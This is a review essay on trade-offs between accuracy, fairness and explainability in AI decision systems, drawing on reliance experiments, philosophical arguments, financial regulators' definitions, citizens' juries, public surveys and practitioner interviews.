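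Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has poor access to doctors and costs £3,000 a year, while the other costs £5,000. If a hospital uses predicted spending to rank patients by need, a model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second patient as needier. Correcting the ranking makes the model less accurate about spending but more accurate about illness, which is what the hospital wanted to know. Fazelpour therefore recommends treating an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy as a reason to examine what the model predicts before choosing a balance.

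A better target will usually still be a substitute for what the model is meant to measure. If the hospital counts diagnosed conditions instead of spending, it will still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Some trade-offs also remain when the target is good. If two groups default on loans at different rates, a model cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across the groups, however well the lender records defaults.

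Developers often measure interpretability by counting the rules or branches in a model, but this can be a poor substitute for what they want, which may be trust, safety or better decisions. Fazelpour cites a 2019 study in which people lost trust in predictions when they learned that a simple decision tree had produced them. A developer who had given up accuracy to gain their trust would have lost both. If the aim is safety, testing an accurate model on varied groups of patients may achieve more than simplifying it.

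### Models as part of a team

In medicine, lending and child welfare, a person often makes the final decision with the help of a model's predictions. The most accurate model does not always lead to the best decisions, because a model's value depends partly on whether its mistakes differ from those of the person using it.

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. Model A diagnoses 90 correctly, but the doctor is also wrong about the other 10, so the doctor cannot correct any of its mistakes. Model B diagnoses 85 correctly, and the doctor is right about 12 of the 15 patients it gets wrong. If the doctor overruled model B in exactly those 12 cases, 97 patients would get the correct diagnosis.

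This benefit depends on the doctor recognising model B's mistakes. To do better than model A, the doctor has to catch at least six of the 12 without overruling any correct diagnoses. Interpretability might help, and Fazelpour cites research in which developers accepted a less accurate model so that experts could better predict when it would fail. Combining people and models can also change fairness, since a system built from fair parts may be unfair as a whole, and biases in a model and its user may offset each other.

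### Effects over time

People who use a model regularly learn when they can trust it, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose a hospital's model makes 15 mistakes per 100 patients, all of them about patients over 50. A nurse learns this, checks only the older patients and catches 12 of the mistakes, so three get through. An update then reduces the total to ten, five about older patients and five about younger ones. The nurse catches four of the five about older patients but none of the others, so six mistakes now get through, twice as many as before the model became more accurate.

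Fazelpour cites 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues on updates of this kind. Developers can restrict an update so that the model still behaves as its users expect. This may make the model less accurate by itself but improve the final decisions. In the invented hospital, they could also tell the nurse what had changed, though this is harder if the model changes often or has thousands of users.

Short-term gains in fairness can also reverse. A lender might approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group to equalise approval rates. If some of them cannot repay, the policy has made lending decisions less accurate, and the defaults damage those borrowers' credit records and may widen the gap that the lender wanted to close.

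Fazelpour shows that giving up some model accuracy can improve decisions, but not that it usually does. Fazelpour also expects new conflicts to appear once organisations look beyond the model. For example, involving more people in designing a system can delay it, and defining a "good applicant" precisely can remove an ambiguity that had allowed groups with different priorities to cooperate.

### How people respond to AI advice

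In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their minds. Half the participants also saw an explanation made with LIME, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. The results below exclude one participant who failed a check.

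| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Changed a right answer when the AI was wrong | 28.1% | 30.6% |

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites a study as a case where a much more accurate system failed to improve decisions. The system was 86% accurate in general, but people who saw only its advice became slightly less accurate. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. The system was less accurate than the participants on those reviews, so the result does not show that people fail to benefit from good advice.

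Without explanations, participants were almost as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so they could barely distinguish good advice from bad. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs, and they had changed their answers at the same rates, they would have been right about 65% of the time, well above their own accuracy but 21 points below the AI's. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was, and they may have become attached to their first answers.

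Knowing a system's accuracy may not improve people's decisions much. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

People may also stop checking a system they know is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a person who checks the AI's advice only when the likely benefit is worth the effort. Suppose a recruiter who checks everything catches half of the AI's mistakes. With an AI that is 75% accurate, the recruiter would be right 87.5% of the time. If the recruiter stops checking because a new AI is more accurate, that AI must be right more than 87.5% of the time for decisions to improve.

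Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The candidates' data came from an international survey that had tested their mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgments. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI aids, and those with an aid knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table gives estimates for the other 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters, and excludes 19 people who failed an attention check.

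| Aid | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.7% | 7.4 | 29 |
| 85% accurate | 74.6% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Almost always correct | 85.2% | 7.9 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters did worse with AI that was 85% accurate than with AI that was 75% accurate. This conclusion rests on a confidence-weighted score, which gives more credit for confident correct answers, and the difference in that score was only borderline significant. The gap of about one point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Neither group did worse than recruiters without AI, although Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book that says those with high-quality AI did.

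The difference in effort is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker aid spent about ten seconds longer on each application and followed its advice less often. The experiment therefore supports the more modest conclusion that making the aid ten points more accurate produced no detectable improvement in decisions. Recruiters with the 85% aid would have been right about ten points more often if they had always followed it. Those with the almost perfect aid still got about 15% of decisions wrong because they sometimes overruled it.

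Dell'Acqua suggests designing AI to keep users attentive where their judgement is needed, rather than simply giving people worse tools. Training people to use a tool may not be enough. Buijsman describes a 2023 study of 758 consultants, some of whom used the language model GPT-4. On a business problem where the model lacked important context, those who used it without training did 16% worse than consultants who worked without it, and those with brief training did 29% worse. On a product innovation task, which suited the model, individual performance rose by 40%.

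Accuracy still matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes that people working with AI often outperform people working alone but do worse than the AI alone. An organisation that cares only about the number of correct decisions might therefore remove the person. That would be risky, because nobody would be there to notice if the AI failed in ways its tests had not covered.

### Whether explanations help people judge advice

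An explanation can improve decisions without helping people judge whether the advice is right. If an AI is usually right and an explanation makes people follow it more often, their accuracy will rise even if they accept more of its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to measure over-reliance (following wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations increased the share of cases in which people responded appropriately to the AI's advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, these results don't justify concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

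More persuasive explanations do not appear to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some people also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Neither the presence nor the style of an explanation significantly affected people's accuracy, but explanations led people to rely more on the model both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

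One reason may be that people judge an explanation by how plausible it sounds. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier research that people tend to believe long written explanations without closely checking their facts or logic. People may also examine an AI's reasoning less carefully when they already agree with its conclusion, according to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). For example, a doctor who expects a certain diagnosis may accept bad reasons for it.

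Making the model itself easier to follow can also backfire. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people. Participants were better at anticipating a model's predictions when it was clear and used few inputs, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. Showing them a clear model also made them worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, seemingly because of information overload. An organisation that gives up accuracy for interpretability therefore cannot assume that its staff will catch more errors. Developers and auditors might still catch more, since they have more time and are looking for flaws.

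Some explanations do help. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words made people more likely to accept right advice, without significantly increasing their acceptance of wrong advice. This suggests slightly better judgement, though the result was only borderline significant. If people changed their answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but received advice that was right 86% of the time, they would get about 67% of answers right with explanations and 65% without them.

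Explanations may help most when they give people something to check. Buijsman cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), who tailored explanations to a task so that people could check the AI more easily. Over-reliance fell and decisions improved. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People over-relied less when they were given sources or when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent.

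A chatbot might tell a tenant that a lease allows early cancellation because such clauses are common. This sounds reasonable but gives the tenant nothing to check. If the chatbot instead quotes a clause and gives its page number, the tenant can look it up. Neither answer shows how the chatbot works, but the second makes a mistake easier to find.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used an AI's explanations more often also said they relied on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. These are correlations, so the evidence may have made people more cautious, or cautious people may have been more likely to consult it.

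Explanations may also keep people alert when a system gets worse. In a 2024 study by Spatola that Buijsman describes, a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles by giving either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and still did after it became less accurate. A comparison made only while the chatbot was reliable would not have shown this benefit.

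The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations which rank a model's inputs by importance rarely help people and AI together perform better than either does alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) adds that the best kind of support depends on the task. An organisation therefore has to test explanations with the people who will use them, including on cases where the AI is wrong.

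### The case for putting reliability first

Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently reliable system does not need to be explainable. Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). A less accurate system leaves more diseases undiagnosed and leads to more unnecessary tests. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the risks.

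London also argued that medicine has always used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. If patients accept all this, it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate AI system because it is opaque.

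Doctors can justify using a drug they do not understand by observing what happens to patients who take it. A model's accuracy on past scans shows that its outputs match the correct labels, but not that patients live longer when doctors use it. The equivalent evidence would be a trial comparing patients whose doctors had the model with patients whose doctors did not. If an opaque model improved patients' outcomes in such a trial, the comparison with aspirin would be much stronger.

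*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) develops a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that doctors can be justified in believing an AI system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, they could trust the system's recommended dose of chemotherapy without knowing how the system calculated it.

Buijsman explains that this standard covers not only test scores but also how people built and maintained the system, and whether experts have reason to think its inputs bear on the question. A model that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would fail even if it scored well, because experts have no reason to treat facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality. Experts can judge this without following the model's calculations, but they need to know what it uses as evidence.

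Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, examined three purposes that explanations might serve and argued that each can be met in other ways:

- Justifying a belief: a reliable process can justify relying on a result, as Durán and Jongsma also hold.
- Preventing discrimination: an organisation can compare outcomes between groups and correct disparities without understanding the model.
- Reconciling disagreements between a person and an AI: it may be enough to know which inputs the model considered.

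The reply about discrimination is strong for patterns across many cases, because a lender can calculate false positive rates for two groups from outcomes alone. But an applicant cannot learn from those rates whether the lender treated their own case fairly. The reply about disagreements has less support, since showing people which inputs mattered has usually done little to improve their decisions.

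Buijsman reads all three arguments as appeals to outcomes and compares them with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, even though it sometimes fails. If the same test applies to AI systems, we should measure how often the whole procedure reaches the right decision, including what doctors, judges or loan officers do with the output.

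### The case for explanation

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) answer London largely on the same terms, by considering what happens to patients. They argue that a less accurate system can produce better health if doctors use it more or interpret it better. Experts are especially prone to reject an algorithm's advice, particularly if they have seen it make mistakes or find it opaque. Hatherley and colleagues say that even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, developers may have to accommodate it, because patients don't benefit from a black-box system that doctors ignore.

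In a 2019 study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then interpret themselves. One said that AI used this way "doesn't have to be very accurate". These pathologists may gain more from knowing why the system marked an area than from a slight improvement in its accuracy. However, a system that misses a tumour could still do harm if the pathologist looks only at the areas it marks.

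These points are consistent with London's view, which allows for a less accurate model if its other benefits outweigh the risk. They identify possible benefits, but someone still has to show that these occur. Doctors might come to accept an opaque system after seeing good results, and the experiments on clear models give little reason to assume that interpretability alone will improve their decisions. Hatherley and colleagues oppose only a blanket preference for accuracy and do not reject black-box medical AI.

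Other defenders of explanation, whose work Buijsman reviews, argue that more than outcomes matters. Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to present their interests, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes. For example, loan applicants can save for a larger deposit if they know the rules, and object to the reasons for a refusal if they are told them. Vaassen (2022) argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Chan (2023) argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment to respect patients' dignity and autonomy.

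Lazar (2024) argues that organisations exercise power through AI, and that in a democracy those who hold power over others owe them an account of how they use it, even if they use it well. A benefits office that always reached the right decision but never gave reasons would still leave claimants subject to a power they could not question. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, because the problem exists even when every decision is right.

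An organisation can meet part of this demand without explaining its model. It can disclose the system's purpose, how well it works, which biases it has and how people can appeal. Buijsman notes that these disclosures let people object to the system as a whole but not to the reasoning in their own case. Suppose a lender refuses someone because its records wrongly show a missed payment. The applicant can correct the error after seeing the data. If the data are right but the lender has treated two years of caring for a child as a sign of unreliability, the applicant needs to know that reasoning to challenge it.

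The appeal to autonomy does not determine how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. A patient with a treatable cancer may care most about a correct diagnosis, while a defendant facing detention may insist on being able to respond to the case against them. London's argument is strongest where an error is deadly and an explanation would change little, and weakest where people need reasons to contest or influence a decision.

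### Whether current methods provide the explanations needed

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should want explanations, because explanations could help people decide when to follow an AI, help those affected challenge mistakes, and help developers prevent the same mistakes from recurring. An explainable system that starts out slightly less accurate might therefore lead to better decisions over time. But this argument supports using today's explanation methods only if they serve these purposes.

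Experiments offer little evidence that explanations help people decide when to follow a model's advice. Buijsman replies that common explanation methods often fail even to help people predict a model's outputs, so the experiments may show only that these methods do not produce understanding. This is plausible for many of the studies, but it does not account for the results of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose participants were better at predicting a clear model's outputs and worse at catching its large mistakes. Understanding how a model works and noticing when it is wrong seem to be partly separate skills.

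An explanation must identify the reasons that produced a decision if it is to help someone challenge it. Post-hoc methods can misdescribe those reasons, and a loan applicant may then waste an appeal disputing a factor that did not affect the outcome. A counterfactual explanation can correctly show that a smaller debt would have led to approval without showing that the lender was right to give debt so much weight. Hatherley and colleagues call this the difference between explaining a judgement and justifying it, and someone contesting a decision often needs both.

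Developers trying to correct a system can sometimes find the fault from its outputs alone. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and the similar shape and colour made the cause easy to guess. Subtler faults are harder to diagnose. Buijsman sees promise in methods that find and change the parts of a neural network responsible for a behaviour, but the changes do not always have the intended effect.

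If organisations had to explain every model fully, they would have to stop using many accurate systems in high-stakes decisions. Buijsman thinks that would go too far, and concedes that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system if it still leads to better results in practice.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision. An opaque model can contribute as long as the person responsible can give the full reasons for the decision without referring to the model. This rules out many systems that recommend a decision for a person to approve or overrule, but allows AI to help in other ways.

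For example, one system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. It leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who makes it from the test results and can explain it in ordinary medical terms.

In a Swedish breast-screening study, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally examine each scan. The AI and the remaining radiologist worked independently, and the patient had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. The arrangement saved time and detected more cancers. Doctors still made the final diagnosis from those tests.

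The third example is a health insurer that uses AI to approve straightforward claims automatically. People whose claims succeed have little need to contest the decision. Employees assess the remaining claims without AI, so anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

These arrangements avoid having a person supervise a system that is usually right, which is when over-reliance is most likely. But the opaque model still influences the decision. If the sepsis system fails to suggest a diagnosis, the doctor may never test for it, and the omission will not appear in the explanation of the final decision. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain skilled at choosing tests, but they may lose that skill if the system usually chooses for them.

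In the screening study, a woman whom only the AI flagged could get a clear explanation of her eventual diagnosis but not of why she had to return for tests. Buijsman acknowledges that calling someone back is itself a high-stakes decision because false alarms can have serious consequences. In the insurance case, claimants have to wait for an employee if the AI does not approve their claim. If the model sends one group's claims to employees more often, that group will face longer delays without any explanation, even if every final decision is fair. The insurer could detect this by comparing waiting times, as Krishnan's reply about discrimination suggests, but could not necessarily tell an individual why their claim took longer.

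The proposal is also harder to apply when the decision depends on a prediction that nobody can check in time. Unlike a doctor, who can test for sepsis, a lender can't check today whether a borrower will default next year. The lender could copy the insurer by letting a model approve the safest applications and asking employees to judge the others independently. Suppose the model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and employees judge 75% of the remaining 300 correctly, when the model would have judged 80% correctly. The lender could then explain every refusal, but it would make 15 more wrong decisions than if the model had decided every case, even though it kept its most accurate model.

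## How different groups interpret and rank the principles

A lender that accepts 15 more wrong decisions so that its staff can explain every refusal has ranked explanation above accuracy. Its applicants, engineers and regulators may rank the two differently, and may mean different things by "explanation". Researchers have asked several of these groups to make such choices, and the answers vary with what the system is used for, how the question is worded and who a mistake would harm.

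### Competing definitions of explainability

Financial regulators have not agreed on what explainability means. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collected several official definitions:

| Body | Meaning of explainability | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US regulatory agencies, jointly | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | Not stated |
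| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator | How far bank staff reasonably understand the AI's decision processes and outcomes | Bank staff |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Easy-to-understand information lets people affected by an outcome see how the system arrived at it | People affected |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and insurers | How far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms | Not stated, but plain language must be enough |
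| International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how a system makes decisions or predictions | Varies: auditors need more technical detail than policyholders |

A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose the imaginary lender uses its points-based scorecard but keeps the points table secret. Its staff can follow every score, and the workings are easy to describe in plain language, so the scorecard meets the OCC and PRA definitions. It fails the OECD definition because a refused applicant learns nothing about how the lender reached its decision.

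Suppose the lender buys a neural network from a software company, and the software tells each refused applicant which change would have led to approval. On a generous reading, that meets the OECD's definition, but it doesn't meet the OCC's if the lender's own staff don't understand how the network reaches its decisions. Many firms are in a similar position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by two UK regulators in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. The software company's engineers could write a technical file on how the network turns inputs into outputs, which might satisfy the US agencies' joint definition but not the PRA's.

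Even the basic terms have no agreed definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and point out that NIST uses the two words the other way round. They also say a supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and that how much is enough depends on the context and the supervisor's requirements. Two supervisors could therefore apply the same definition to the same model and disagree about whether it is explainable enough.

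### What each group needs an explanation for

Developers looking for faults need to see patterns in the model's behaviour across many cases. Auditors and supervisors, who can read technical material, also look at the whole model, to check that it works as documented and will keep working when conditions change. People affected by a decision usually want to challenge or learn from that one decision.

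A deployer's staff did not build the model, but they may have to defend one of its outputs to a customer, a manager or a regulator. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance. One had built a credit-scoring model and used SHAP charts to show colleagues on the business side how much each input contributed. The colleagues could not understand the charts because they were used to the coefficients of simpler statistical models, so the developer had to translate the charts by hand into descriptions of how each input affected the score.

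Another interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said that explanations become more technical the further back one traces a decision. A customer may only need to know that their balance is too low, whereas an auditor needs to know how the earlier steps led to that answer. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most existing requirements do not distinguish between these audiences.

### Two citizens' juries

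The most detailed evidence on how members of the public weigh accuracy against explanation comes from two citizens' juries, held in Coventry and Manchester in early 2019. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence for several days before answering a policy question. The ICO and a health research centre commissioned both juries to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

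Each jury had 18 members. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match national opinion on automated decisions. According to the Jefferson Center, which helped design and run the juries, the programme lasted five days. The jurors spent two days learning about AI and the law, and heard one expert argue for performance and another for explanation. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer them a rehabilitation programme.

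For each use, the jurors voted for one of three systems:

- System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B was as accurate as an expert. People could find out which inputs mattered, but not how they mattered.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Use | System A | System B | System C | Jurors who thought it very or fairly important for the individual to get an explanation |
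|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0% | 14% | 86% | 28% |
| Kidney matching | 3% | 6% | 92% | 36% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% | 67% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% | 72% |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and avoiding failed transplants. One pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. In recruitment, many saw less need for accuracy because there may be no single best person for a job, and they thought feedback could help rejected applicants do better. In criminal justice, jurors thought an explanation could help offenders change and give them and the police something to discuss. Jurors also worried more about biased data in these two areas than in medicine, although some thought AI might be less biased than individual police officers.

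Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that policymakers should consider different rules for different fields instead of a general right to explanation. The jurors' reasons suggest that what people can do with an explanation may matter more than the field. For example, a patient who is refused an operation may be more like the rejected job applicant than the stroke patient, but the juries did not consider such a case.

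The jurors also may not have considered everyone affected by the kidney system. One compared a match to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. But a kidney given to one patient can't go to another, and patients the system repeatedly passes over have more reason to ask why. Another juror did worry that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

The organisers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to reflect how real systems perform. The votes therefore show what jurors would choose if they had to give up accuracy for explanation, but not whether the trade-off is necessary in practice. Recruitment and criminal justice often rely on tables of data, where the measured loss of accuracy from using an understandable system is frequently small, so a system nearly as accurate as C and as clear as A might exist.

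The contrast between medicine and the other fields may partly reflect who gave evidence. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke patients. For the other two cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from job applicants or defendants. Both juries saw the same material, so their agreement does not rule this out. They disagreed on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B and the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems.

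### Surveys of the public

Larger surveys help show why people who say they value explanations may still choose a system without them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In three of them, participants considered 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for the system to be explainable, even if it was accurate. Representative samples in both countries gave an average rating of about 3.7, with high-stakes uses about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones. In the initial study, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Whether the AI decided or only advised made no significant difference to the ratings.

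A further study varied the stakes and the scarcity of the resource within the same use, such as allocating vaccines. Explanation mattered more to participants when the stakes were higher, and also when there was not enough for everyone. In another study, participants rated explanation only slightly less important for a system with 90% accuracy than for one with 60%.

In the remaining two studies, participants had to choose by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. People were therefore most willing to give up explanation in the same conditions that made them value it most. Both findings can hold if a serious decision makes people care more about both qualities but increases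 their concern about mistakes more, which may be what happened.

The preference for accuracy was modest. In both studies the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers were spread) from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explanation. When each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, the effects of both were extremely small. The slider may have biased answers towards accuracy, since few people would want an AI that is not at all accurate, however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may also have pushed answers towards accuracy.

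Many surveys about explainable AI do not present a trade-off with accuracy. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 61% said that information on how AI systems made decisions about them would make them more comfortable with AI. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, also without a trade-off. These results show that people want explanations, but not how much accuracy they would give up for them.

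In one survey that did make people compare combinations of features, patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy, unlike the juries. The 2026 review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes this work by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% to 16.0%. These weights depend on the options offered. If the systems in a survey differ little in accuracy, accuracy will get little weight even from people who care about it a lot. The patients may also have had less urgent decisions in mind than the jurors, who were thinking about strokes.

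### Choosing a system for an organisation

Patients and applicants rarely choose the system that assesses them. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), 468 people took the role of a deployer. Each considered one of four uses: predicting an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loan applicants or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. They chose between a system that was 75% accurate and fully transparent, one that was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and one that was 95% accurate and not transparent.

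Across all four uses, about a third of participants chose each system. The researchers' statistical model implies that about 43% chose the most accurate one for the eye disease, compared with about 29% for hiring or credit and 31% for criminal justice. This is the same pattern as in the juries, but much weaker. Unlike the jurors, participants had no expert evidence, spent an average of just over two minutes on the choice, and were choosing for an organisation rather than as members of the public. An eye disease that develops slowly is also less of an emergency than a stroke. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. The use, the wording and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices, so individuals facing the same decision often disagreed.

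Half of the participants read how often each system was right, and half read how often it was wrong. The wording had no significant effect on which system they chose, although those who read accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more and considered it more competent. Hunsicker and colleagues also told some participants that they would have to justify their choice. These participants seemed to favour accuracy, but the effect disappeared when the researchers excluded those who had not noticed the instruction, so they did not interpret it. A real manager who might have to answer for the system's mistakes could behave differently.

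Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners, who ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, regulatory compliance, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system must meet before anyone considers its other qualities. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues would use the system. Cost and speed mattered less, unless the budget was too small or the system too slow for the job. The researchers did not analyse the rankings statistically, because the sample was small and they mainly wanted to hear people's reasons.

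Rankings can be misleading. Some interviewees ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, not because they would give it up. The meaning of accuracy also depended on the system. For a credit-scoring model, it meant few wrong predictions, but for a chatbot that answers questions about internal documents, it meant that the answers actually came from those documents.

Demand for explanations also depended on whether a regulator asked for them. One interviewee said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". Another, who worked where regulation was weaker, said they were not really asked how a model worked. Most of the interviewees' institutions were European, so professionals elsewhere might give compliance and explanation less priority.

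### People who bear the errors

Most participants in these studies would not personally suffer from the errors they were willing to accept. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared how welfare claimants and non-claimants weigh speed against accuracy. Although the study did not cover explanation, the difference between the groups matters for any trade-off in which one group bears most of the errors.

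Their three studies had 3,249 participants in total. In a representative US sample, people read about AI systems that would decide on claims one to six weeks sooner than public servants but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more of them. They rated each system from 0 (definitely prefer a public servant) to 100 (definitely prefer the AI). On average, they accepted a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. In a UK study of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, the figure was 5 points.

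In both countries, claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by almost 6 points on the 100-point scale. An average over the whole population would largely hide this modest gap. Claimants made up about a fifth of the US sample, so the overall average was only about 1 point below the non-claimant average and nearly 5 points above the claimant average. A government that followed the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of people who do not depend on the system.

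People who wanted to take claimants' side might not know what claimants preferred. When non-claimants predicted claimants' answers, they overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 points in the UK, where the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. Knowing claimants or having claimed other benefits did not noticeably improve their predictions. UK claimants predicted non-claimants' answers without any clear bias.

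In another US study, participants chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though they are the ones waiting for money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. The study does not show whether an explanation is one of them.

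The UK study also found that telling people about a right to appeal to a public servant did not change how they traded speed for accuracy. Yet 65% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey said appeal procedures would make them more comfortable with AI. The results may both be right, since people can feel more comfortable with a system without accepting more errors from it. So a government could not assume from the survey that adding appeals would make a less accurate system acceptable.

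### People who build AI systems

Developers interpret the principles in their own ways. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the government's eight AI principles. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy in 17. Fairness came up in 10, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in 3.

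The interviewers began by asking each person for the three or four principles most relevant to their work, so these counts do not rank what the developers thought important in general. Some of the systems did not make decisions about people, and one participant was unsure what fairness would mean for such a system.

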